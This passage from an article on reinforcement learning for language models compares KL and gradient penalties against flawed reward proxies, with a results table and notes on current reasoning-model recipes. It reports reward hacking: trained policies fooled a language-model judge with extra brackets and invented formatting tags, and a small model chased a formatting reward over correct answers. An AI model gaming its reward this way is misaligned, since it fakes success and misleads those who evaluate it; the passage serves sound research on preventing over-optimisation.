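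The reasoning is that if similar responses have similar true values, a large difference between their proxy scores must be an error. The proof assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model outputs discrete tokens, and it is unclear how to measure similarity between texts. A single wrong digit can make a mathematical answer wrong, so the true reward may also have sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that their method might favour a region where the proxy is flat but wrong.

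The experiments compared the gradient penalty with a KL penalty on three kinds of proxy. The first was a reward model, and success was the policy's win rate against the dataset's responses. The other two scored answers to GSM8K problems, and success was accuracy on test questions. One used fixed rules that rewarded a correct answer and the right format, and the other replaced the correctness rule with a language model judge.

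| Proxy and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

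Whether a KL penalty helped depended on the proxy. With fixed rules as the proxy, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With a judge as the proxy, training without a penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy to 1.9%. The judge had access to the correct answers, but policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

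Fixed rules did not prevent every problem. Without a penalty, the smaller model optimised for the easy formatting reward at the expense of correct answers. On a harder set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving on the easiest questions after the first 250 steps but got slightly worse on the hardest.

The gradient penalty did best in every row of the table. It also did best with a 3-billion-parameter policy trained against a reward model, winning 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% with a KL penalty. With the most accurate of three reward models, however, resetting the reference policy worked slightly better. The gradient penalty added little computation, because generating responses took far longer than updating the policy. These are small models, and the researchers were testing their own method. In the reward model tests, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training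 preferences and judged the results.

### What current reasoning models use

Developers of reasoning models, which learn to work through problems before answering, have often dropped the KL penalty so that the models learn faster. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers gave this reason. Accounts of Kimi's practice differ. Lambert says none of its recipes from K2 to K3 uses the penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping it for stability.

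Lambert and his co-authors measured the effect of a small KL penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Instability increased when the agent took more than ten turns, and there was none below five turns.

Long tasks with tools create a different kind of drift. One program generates the responses and another updates the policy, and the two can give different probabilities for the same token even when their parameters are identical. The policy may also change before a long task finishes and training uses the results. The update then relies on responses from a policy that differs from the one it is changing.

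Developers have therefore brought back constraints, but these now measure drift from the *sampling policy*, the policy that generated the responses. The method of Qi and colleagues is one example, and Lambert describes similar ones for GLM-5 and Kimi. These methods ignore tokens for which the two policies differ too much. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that Qi's method ignores a token only if the policy is already outside the limit and the update would push it further out, but the method does nothing to pull the policy back.

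These constraints make training more stable, but they cannot replace a KL penalty as protection against a flawed proxy, because the sampling policy changes along with the policy being trained. Lambert shows a run without a KL penalty in which the divergence from the starting policy rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed over about a million episodes. He calls this shape healthy, and it may well be, but the chart shows the reward used for training, which would also climb if the policy were over-optimising.
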